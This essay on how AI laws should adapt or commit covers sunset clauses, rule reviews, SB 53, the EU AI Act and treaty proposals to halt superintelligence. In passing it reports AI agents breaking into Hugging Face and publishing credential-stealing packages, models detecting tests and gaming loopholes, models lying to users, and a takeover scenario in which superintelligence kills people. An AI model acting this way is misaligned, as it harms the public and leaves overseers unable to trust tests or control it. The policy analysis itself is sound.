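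A conditional duty is the legal version of the if-then commitments that AI companies make. California's AI safety law, *California SB 53* (2025), contains a small one. The state's Office of Emergency Services can let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state one, provided the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. If the federal government later weakens its rule, the office must withdraw the permission. Neither step requires a new law.

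Time-limited experiments suit a minister who expects to learn from how a technology is used. European medicines regulators have tried approving some drugs in stages, starting with the patients who have most to gain and widening the approval as data arrive. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) suggests that agencies could sometimes design a rule so that they can test whether it works and then adjust it.

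Small trials are poor at detecting rare harms, though. Suppose serious accidents normally happen once in every hundred laboratory-years, and the minister lets 20 laboratories use unsupervised AI for two years. Even if the systems made accidents five times as common, there would be a 13 per cent chance of no serious accidents during the trial. She should fix the size of the trial in advance, because after a first year without accidents everyone may want to expand it on very little evidence.

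### Whether sunset clauses produce a real review

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates on the other two and renewed them several times with little change.

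Then in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of those two provisions to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. A sunset clause can force legislators to vote without requiring anyone to find out how the law is working. Here the deadline gave critics a vote they might not otherwise have got, but the information came from a leak.

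A law can also expire for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years. Researchers who had evaluated it for the Justice Department thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions, and the House of Representatives never voted on renewal.

Texas gets more from its sunset law because it pays people to do the reviews. Since 1977, most state agencies have faced periodic abolition unless the legislature renews them. A commission with its own staff first studies each agency and recommends changes. The legislature has abolished or merged dozens of agencies this way and reorganised many others.

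Expiry dates can be expensive for investors. The federal tax credit for wind power lapsed three times between 1999 and 2003, and according to the industry's own figures, new installations fell by between 73 and 93 per cent in the years that followed. The minister could limit this cost by choosing which provisions expire. A permanent duty to report on laboratory AI would maintain the supply of evidence, while an emergency power to shut systems down could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it. If she gave a safety rule an expiry date instead, a deadlocked legislature could let the protection lapse while the danger was growing.

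### How often regulators revise rules on schedule

Regulators' reviews of existing rules have a worse record than their popularity suggests. Since the 1970s, American presidents of both parties have ordered agencies to re-examine old rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US programmes that had done so. From 32 reported initiatives, they kept those in which officials had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and had systematically sought new evidence for the review.

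Only five of the 32 initiatives passed. More than half failed an earlier check that the initiative had happened and had changed rules of some substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and his co-authors could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other programmes either changed rules or collected evidence, but not both.

The researchers found their cases by asking around and reading reports, so these numbers are not a success rate for regulation in general. But this search favoured programmes that somebody thought worth mentioning, so ordinary rules probably do no better.

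The highway safety agency was among the agencies that studied their old rules without revising them. Its staff knew of no case in which it had used its series of studies to adjust a rule. Three years later, Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for retrospective economic analyses good enough to judge past federal rules and found them for only five rules, all from the highway safety agency.

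The best of the successful programmes covers air pollution. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. It has missed that schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, it completed reviews for all six, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The rules on airborne particles improved the most. Congress paid for ten years of research timed to feed the coming reviews, and the EPA moved from regulating all suspended dust and smoke to regulating the fine particles that do most of the harm. McCray and colleagues think the promise of a review was useful because few people will fund research on a question that officials have already settled.

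In each of the five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. Air crash investigation shows why this separation matters. Until 1975, the investigating board belonged to the same department as the aviation regulator. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners, critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent. The authorities have since adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations.

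Most reviews lack this separation. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, examined presidential orders and major laws on such reviews and found that they nearly always call for the issuing agency to review one rule at a time, focusing mostly on whether the rule is still relevant and what it costs. Such reviews may make a rule cheaper, but they can't show the combined effect of several rules or what one agency could learn from another. A 2019 working paper of the same name, by Wiener and Bennear, adds that an agency may find it awkward to criticise its own past work and may prefer to use its staff for something new.

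Agencies also worry that frequent changes will make a rule hard to enforce, since companies may see no reason to comply with one that might soon disappear. Companies are often wary of frequent changes too, and McCray and colleagues speculate that many would rather keep a bad rule than have one that changes and upsets their plans. At the IRGC conference, Kenneth Oye, one of McCray's co-authors, noted that established companies have already adapted to the existing rules and expect revisions to make them stricter.

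Separation is hard to keep when a review becomes political. The Biden administration dismissed every member of the EPA's scientific committee on air pollution in 2021, and the Trump administration did the same in 2025. A scheduled review of fuel-economy standards for cars also became political. In 2012 the government set targets up to 2025 and promised to re-examine them midway. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA concluded that the targets were still appropriate. In April 2018, under his successor, it concluded that they weren't. Petrol was cheaper than the 2012 forecasts had assumed, which was a real reason to reconsider the targets, but carmakers could reasonably conclude that the election mattered more than the evidence.

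### Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA

The US rules on genetic engineering are an example of revision working fairly well. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but the risk was unknown.

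In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers would also have to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

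The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were a condition of receiving NIH money, not a statute. The NIH could revise them by publishing a proposal, taking comments and consulting an advisory committee. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have put controls into law, but passed none.

Meanwhile, NIH scientists tested the fears by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria, then exposing mice to the bacteria. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

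If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, each of those steps might have required another act. But the flexible version was weak on democratic control. The NIH was promoting the research it regulated, and the scientists advising it wanted to do the experiments. In 1978 the government enlarged the advisory committee and added more people from outside the field, which helped but didn't remove the conflict of interest. Companies that took no federal money weren't bound by the guidelines and followed them voluntarily.

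The recombinant DNA case is also easier than AI in one respect, because scientists could use mice in a sealed room to test the main question, whether an accident could start an epidemic. The Asilomar organisers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the evidence that justified relaxing the rules had little bearing on misuse.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, before scientists had agreed on what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. Within months, stronger evidence pointed to CFCs as the cause and suggested that halving their use would not be enough.

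The negotiators had prepared for this by requiring expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs at least every four years. The protocol also lets member countries change the schedule for any chemical already on its list, through a process called adjustment. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, subject to extra conditions that protect different groups of countries. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification by national parliaments.

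Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Twice in the early 1990s, the members adopted both kinds of change at the same meeting:

| Meeting | Main change to CFC schedule | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London, June 1990 | End by 2000 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End by 1996 in richer countries | September 1993 | June 1994 |

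The adjustments took eight to ten months. The amendments took 19 to 25 months, and even then they didn't apply to countries that had not ratified them.

An adjustment can bind a country that voted against it. This gives a meeting of diplomats considerable power, but it was acceptable because the parliaments that ratified the treaty had agreed to the procedure, the procedure covered only listed chemicals, and a country could eventually withdraw. In practice, the members have relied on consensus. Courts can still object when a meeting goes further. In 2006, a US appeals court refused to treat the members' later decision on exemptions for a pesticide as binding American law, partly because doing so would raise doubts about whether Congress could hand over such power.

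Industry resisted less than it might have. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and those that were developing substitutes could profit from a faster phase-out. They also knew when the next assessment was due and that any change would probably tighten the limits. AI also has only a few leading developers, but none has a harmless substitute to sell.

### The 100-million-dollar threshold in SB 1047

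AI legislation has often fixed the wrong thing. Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024, would have made the largest AI developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models in an emergency. It applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. (It also covered some expensive modifications of those models.)

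Winter and Bullock argue that the cost threshold made sense in the summer of 2024 but would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones on reasoning problems. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on.

DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of 2 dollars an hour. It left out earlier experiments and salaries, so sceptics often call the figure misleading. That criticism is fair when the figure is used as the cost of building such a model from scratch. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing used in training, at market prices, so the omissions don't weaken the case against its threshold.

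But "obsolete" is too strong. The bill would still have covered the largest American models, such as xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and was well above both thresholds on outside estimates. It would have missed a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities. The thresholds still worked if their purpose was to make the richest developers careful, but if it was to catch every model with the most advanced abilities, they had failed within four months of the veto.

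DeepSeek's base model also fell below SB 1047's computing threshold, needing about 3 × 10^24 operations by an estimate from its published size and training data, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The bill would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027, but the agency could not have changed the 100-million-dollar cost threshold except to adjust it for inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the computing threshold a hundredfold, DeepSeek's model would still have been exempt, because the bill covered only models that exceeded both thresholds.

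Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated in the same way. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a model could match one that needs 10^26 operations today with an eighth as many.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can pass a bill. The record of American agencies gives little support for their further claim that an agency can do so more reliably. An agency that is allowed to update a definition but has no deadline may never do so. The EPA's air standards suggest that the law should also set a deadline and let outsiders sue if the agency misses it.

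Winter and Bullock acknowledge the case against delegation. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had no cost threshold, and they think legislators probably added it to assure start-ups that the law would never reach them. An agency that can redefine who is covered takes away that assurance, and voters can't remove its officials. Winter and Bullock would rely on politicians to supervise the agency and would also limit what it may decide. Some delegation is still hard to avoid, because the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend would be unworkable if every change to the number required a new act.

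### What the EU can update

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides these powers more carefully. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that threshold and add uses to the list of high-risk ones. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

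This is a good answer to the complaint that delegation escapes democratic control, but the US Congress can't copy it exactly. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an agency's decision without presenting a bill to the president.

The Commission has no such power over the Act's core definitions, including the definition of the "serious incidents" that developers of the most powerful models must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, before they added the rules on general-purpose models, and never adapted it. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they damaged nothing physical, so on a narrow reading of the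 definition, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Officials can issue guidelines quickly, but guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

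The Act also has a gap for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale in Europe. LawAI argues that the Hugging Face attack may still fall within the Act, because one of the models involved was public by the time the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company whose next accident involves only internal models could claim that it has no duty to tell the EU about it.

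### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, six days earlier, an amending law called the Omnibus came into force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed most of these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

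The postponement mainly changed when the duties would take effect. They had never applied, so nobody had any experience of how they worked. If the postponement reflected something legislators had learned, we would expect evidence that the duties were mistaken, and changes to their content.

The evidence that Europe wasn't ready is much stronger. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and the Commission missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Indian Express reports that the Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and that a scientific panel set up under the Act wasn't appointed until June 2026. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who resigned from the Commission in 2024, said of the Act's sponsors, "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later."

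Companies also lobbied hard for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. European leaders were already worried about falling behind the United States and China. Unreadiness explains why the plan for August 2026 had to change, but not why governments chose to delay the duties instead of hiring staff sooner or starting with the duties that needed no standards. Lobbying and fear of falling behind probably had more to do with that choice.

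The Commission had first proposed that the rules start a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates that eventually became law. This would have tied the delay to its stated reason. It would also have let the Commission decide when its own work was finished, and companies would not have known when to be ready. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will apply even if the standards are not ready.

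Another part of the Omnibus looks more like learning. After image generators made it easy to create fake nude pictures of real people, legislators added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, to apply from December 2026. But postponing the duties on high-risk uses also delays the evidence about how well they work. Europe will have no experience of enforcing them before the end of 2027, so the next people to review them will still have to guess.

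### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a compromise that requires transparency from large AI developers but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and shutdown switch. It also drops that bill's cost threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

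Both numbers are in the statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies and others, and prefer definitions that outsiders can check. The Legislature then decides whether to follow the recommendations, and an analysis by a California Assembly committee describes the department's role as offering guidance.

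The companies' own safety frameworks are much easier to change. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year and can rewrite it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This keeps the details current, but it gives the power of revision to the companies that the law is meant to restrain, which can drop a burdensome promise as long as they explain why.

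In July 2026, the urgent problem turned out to be SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which the annual review does not cover. Companies must report these incidents, but most kinds count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and companies can argue about what that means. The attack on Hugging Face did not fit this definition well, and the Department of Technology has no duty to consider whether the definition should change.

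The attack changed California's plans faster than any scheduled review. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend amendments within two months, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). He asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents, along with outside evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch", which resemble measures in the bill he had vetoed. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The Legislature must still approve any change to the statute.

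California already has part of what legislators would need if they decided to require AI audits. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes two laws that Newsom signed earlier in 2026. One sets up a way to certify independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

New York's RAISE Act reached similar thresholds through amendment. The version legislators passed in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1, still used the figure of 100 million dollars, though it also covered some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in revenue. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes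 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | In the statute | In the statute |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can add detail without a new law | Almost nobody, apart from accepting equivalent federal reporting rules | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations |

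New York can therefore adjust more of its system without a new bill. How much more is uncertain, because the office is new and no court has ruled on how far its regulations can go beyond the text of the law.

LawAI proposes to move California in the same direction. It wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. It would also make developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, since models below 10^26 operations will probably soon outperform today's best. (Winter and Bullock work at LawAI, so its support for delegation isn't independent of theirs.)

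Giving an agency power to ask for more reports is much less worrying than letting it decide who may build a model, since a mistake would mostly create unnecessary paperwork. Companies may still fear that the list will only grow. The Legislature could address that fear by making each addition expire after three years unless legislators vote to keep it. The office could then respond to a new kind of incident within months, but elected politicians would have to approve anything permanent. If the Legislature were deadlocked, though, California would also lose reporting duties that had proved useful.

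## Recognising when to commit

If officials can easily change a law, companies can expect them to change it, and that expectation alone can stop the law from working. In that case, the government does better to make the law hard to change. It may also have to commit when waiting would remove its chance to choose, or when one possible outcome is permanent and far worse than the rest.

### When people have to rely on a promise

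*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make the best available choice every time and still end up worse off than if it had followed a rule. Economists call this time inconsistency. What looks best today may stop being the best choice once people have acted on it, and people who foresee this won't believe the government will follow the plan.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Suppose that houses there would be worth 10 to their owners, that floods would do 50 of damage, and that levees to prevent the floods would cost 30. (The numbers are invented.)

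| What happens | Result for society |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody builds | 0 |
| People build and the government adds levees | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| People build and the government does nothing | 10 − 50 = −40 |

The government wants nobody to build houses on the flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for levees. Once the houses are there, levees are the better choice, because the result is −20 with them and −40 without. Buyers can work this out, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. A law against building would have kept the result at zero.

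Kydland and Prescott point out that the problem in this example arises even when policymakers agree on their goals and know exactly what their actions will do, so more research wouldn't solve it. It disappears only if people's decisions today don't depend on what they expect the government to do later, or if those decisions don't affect the result.

Binding rules can be harsh, though. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods. Under a strict rule against bailouts, the government would have to refuse to help even innocent victims of a flood.

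The minister faces a version of this problem with her doctoral programmes. A student who starts a four-year doctorate has to guess whether the funding will still be there in year three. If the minister can withdraw it whenever the AI forecasts change, good applicants may go elsewhere, even if she never does. She could guarantee funding for everyone who has already started and stay free to change next year's intake.

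Safety rules can fail in the same way. If laboratories expect the minister to postpone a rule when too few of them are ready, each has a reason not to prepare, and so too few will be ready. Companies that had paid to meet the EU's rules for high-risk AI on time gained little when legislators postponed the rules, and they may prepare more slowly for the new date.

The minister can give up the freedom to decide afresh each time without fixing the policy forever. The rules that Kydland and Prescott study can respond to events, for example by lowering a tax rate in a recession. So an adaptive policy with published triggers is also a commitment, provided she can't ignore a trigger once it is met.

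AI companies' safety pledges are hard to believe when the companies compete. Suppose two companies promise to pause if their models become dangerous. If the models then do, each company would gain 30 by carrying on, whatever the other did, and lose 10 in reputation, so both would carry on. A more solemn promise wouldn't change this. A fine of more than 20 would, but the pledge that Anthropic dropped carried no fine.

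Governments are in a similar position, and no court can impose the fine on them. The Indian Express reported that after a meeting in September 2026, European commissioners were still asking whether stricter rules would cost Europe too much if other countries didn't follow. Many other governments were waiting for the United States and China to move.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI that could overpower humanity. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper proposes that inspectors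 track AI chips, so that neither government has to take the other's word.

### When delay makes the decision

A government that waits for better evidence leaves companies to decide in the meantime. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence they may leave people exposed to serious risks.

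Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms become clearer as it spreads, but by then it is harder to control. AI may be worse, because its harms may not become clearer. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A minister who waits a year could have more test results but less reason to trust them.

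Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government which demands strong evidence before it acts may make that evidence harder to get. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent, because an engineer's written warning can later help someone sue them. Even an accurate record can mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

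"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to keep records and report. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to introduce reporting sooner. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including a register of advanced models and a power for courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States had adopted one.

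Critics may fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. That reply is too generous to policymakers, who can also misuse information, but a reporting duty does little harm by itself. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, because the 17 researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", which would hardly include a duty to report.

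Evidence for regulation can emerge after a bill is vetoed. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wrote that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face later provided some.

### Asbestos

The cost of waiting is clearer for an older hazard. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases in which governments ignored signs of danger. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, one of its chapters, follow the British response to asbestos for a century:

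| Year | What people learned | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs | Nothing |
| 1906 | A doctor described a patient who said that nine workmates had all died at about 30 | An official inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years | It passed dust rules in 1931, but brought only two prosecutions by 1968 |
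| 1955 | Workers exposed for at least 20 years had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer | It left the rules largely unchanged |
| 1964 | Most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year | It set a new dust limit in 1969 that took no account of cancer |
| 1986 | The World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all types caused cancer | It tightened the rules, then banned all asbestos from 1999 |

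A Dutch study estimated the harm from part of the delay in banning asbestos. A ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs, compared with the 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders in costs expected between 1969 and 2030. The study was done for Greenpeace, so the estimated savings may be on the high side, but even half of them would be large.

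Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one period's dust, factories had usually reduced the dust, and the industry could say that conditions were now safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The same problem arises faster with AI, because anyone who dislikes the result of a trial like the one with biology novices can say that newer models have replaced the ones tested.

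The asbestos case doesn't show that governments should ban a technology at the first warning. Asbestos insulation saved energy, and asbestos brake linings saved lives. *The Lancet* wrote in 1967 that outlawing asbestos in all circumstances would be "ludicrous". The journal badly underestimated the deaths, and manufacturers had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s. But a ban would have been hard to justify in 1898. The government could have surveyed workers' health and controlled the dust, which would have cost much less than a ban and produced evidence.

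The Dutch figures also measure the effects of a delay that began after most experts had agreed, so they show the harm from ignoring evidence rather than from waiting for it. And the minister can't learn how often warnings are wrong from a collection of warnings that proved right. The early fears about recombinant DNA were reasonable too, but they turned out to be exaggerated.

### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

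After asbestos killed people, the survivors could still change the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that there would be no survivors if anyone built superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) "using anything remotely like current techniques".

Scher and colleagues outline the argument. Developers make an AI behave well by adjusting billions of numerical weights rather than by specifying its goals, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave in a new situation. Today's models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A far more capable system might kill people to stop them building a rival system, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but nobody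 would survive this failure to learn from it.

They propose a treaty led by the United States and China:

- It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.
- It would allow people to go on using existing models.
- It would keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities.
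- It would ban research aimed at more capable general AI.

The halt could last for decades, but it wouldn't have to be permanent. Governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving the problem of controlling AI and had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

The restriction on research is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They want one because better methods would make their computing thresholds, like California's, outdated. At the rate of progress they assume, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and it would escape monitoring altogether. This is also why they don't want to wait. Chips will have spread further by then, and if someone has already trained a dangerous model, inspectors will have to control how people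 use AI as well as how they train it.

A treaty would also protect against a single bad decision. A restriction on superintelligence has to hold every year because one lapse could be final. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a government under pressure lifts the restriction when it shouldn't. The chance of this happening within 20 years is 64 per cent. If a treaty reduced the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the 20-year chance would fall to 18 per cent. But a treaty that is hard to leave would also be hard to end if researchers solved the problem early.

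*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, asks for less to begin with. MIRI's researchers accept that a halt lacks political support, so they mainly want governments to preserve the option of one. They call this an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide and keep them shut down. As with the proposals for pacing AI development, governments would build it now and perhaps use it later. Yudkowsky wants more. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he would count only an effective treaty that shuts AI down as a success.

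The choice between an immediate ban and an Off Switch depends heavily on whether governments would get a warning in time and act on it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if nobody intervenes. An Off Switch that works in 80 per cent of the cases where it's needed would reduce that to 2 per cent, but one that works in only 20 per cent would reduce it to 8 per cent. A ban has to be more reliable than the Off Switch to justify its greater drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues admit that a secret project could defeat the ban they propose.

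A review in Lawfare argues that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved their main claim, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI share human goals, whether an AI that didn't share them could defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These doubts are a good reason not to be certain of extinction, but they do much less to show that the chance is too small to justify a treaty. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance would be enough.

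### The case for a commitment to openness

Some people want the government to bind itself in the opposite direction. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that governments should otherwise deal with problems as they arise.

The best argument for committing to permit a technology is that mistaken bans are hard to detect. Doctors could eventually count the victims of asbestos, but nobody can count the patients who would have lived if a laboratory had been free to develop a treatment. A government that bans too much may therefore never find out. Investors also need to rely on the rules, because a company won't spend ten years on a product if officials might forbid it before it is finished.

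In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball agrees with critics of regulation that the United States succeeded with computers, software and the internet because it regulated them lightly. He thinks a licensing agency for AI would hold too much power over too basic a technology. But Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a hands-off approach is unlikely to work for AI. He changed his position because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company judged it too dangerous for general release. He wants national transparency rules, government tests for security risks, and private organisations to check companies' safety claims.

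Other optimists fear hasty rules more than regulation itself. Rikki Schlott, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes an interview in which the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni agreed that AI needs regulation but said he was "terrified" of politicians acting out of fear to regulate something they don't understand. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, published in Faster, Please!, reports a similar argument from Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks regulation is inevitable and will be worse if it comes later.

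If Leicht is right, a promise of permanent openness is also time-inconsistent. After a serious AI disaster, voters would demand restrictions, and a government would find it as hard to refuse them as to leave the houses on the flood plain without levees. Investors can foresee this too, so they might trust a moderate law that could survive a disaster more than a promise of no law at all.

### Why each side calls the other's policy irreversible

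Supporters of prohibition say openness can't be undone, because nobody can recall a published model, make researchers forget a method, or be sure of switching off a superintelligence. Supporters of openness can reply that prohibition would be just as permanent. It would need officials with power over chips and researchers around the world, and those officials would help decide whether the danger had passed. The research teams that might have shown the ban was unnecessary would have broken up.

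Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such a treaty, but think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade people who think AI will remain an ordinary technology. To them, the treaty would create a powerful authority to prevent something that isn't going to happen.

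Both sides are right that the other's policy would have permanent effects, but only extinction rules out any recovery. People have overthrown oppressive governments, and a country can make up lost growth, though too late for those who die waiting for a cure. A mistake by the supporters of openness could therefore be much worse, but the minister would still have to judge how likely that mistake is, and so can't settle the dispute just by asking which policy is irreversible.

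### Four questions to ask before committing

She can test a proposed commitment with four questions:

1. Will waiting teach us anything in time? She should be able to name the evidence, say when it is due, and say which result would change her decision.
2. Can we still act afterwards? She needs the legal power and enough time to use it, and whatever she wants to control must still be within reach.
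3. Does anyone need to rely on us? This includes anyone whose decisions today depend on what she will do later.
4. Can we limit the commitment in scope or duration? If so, a mistake will cost less.

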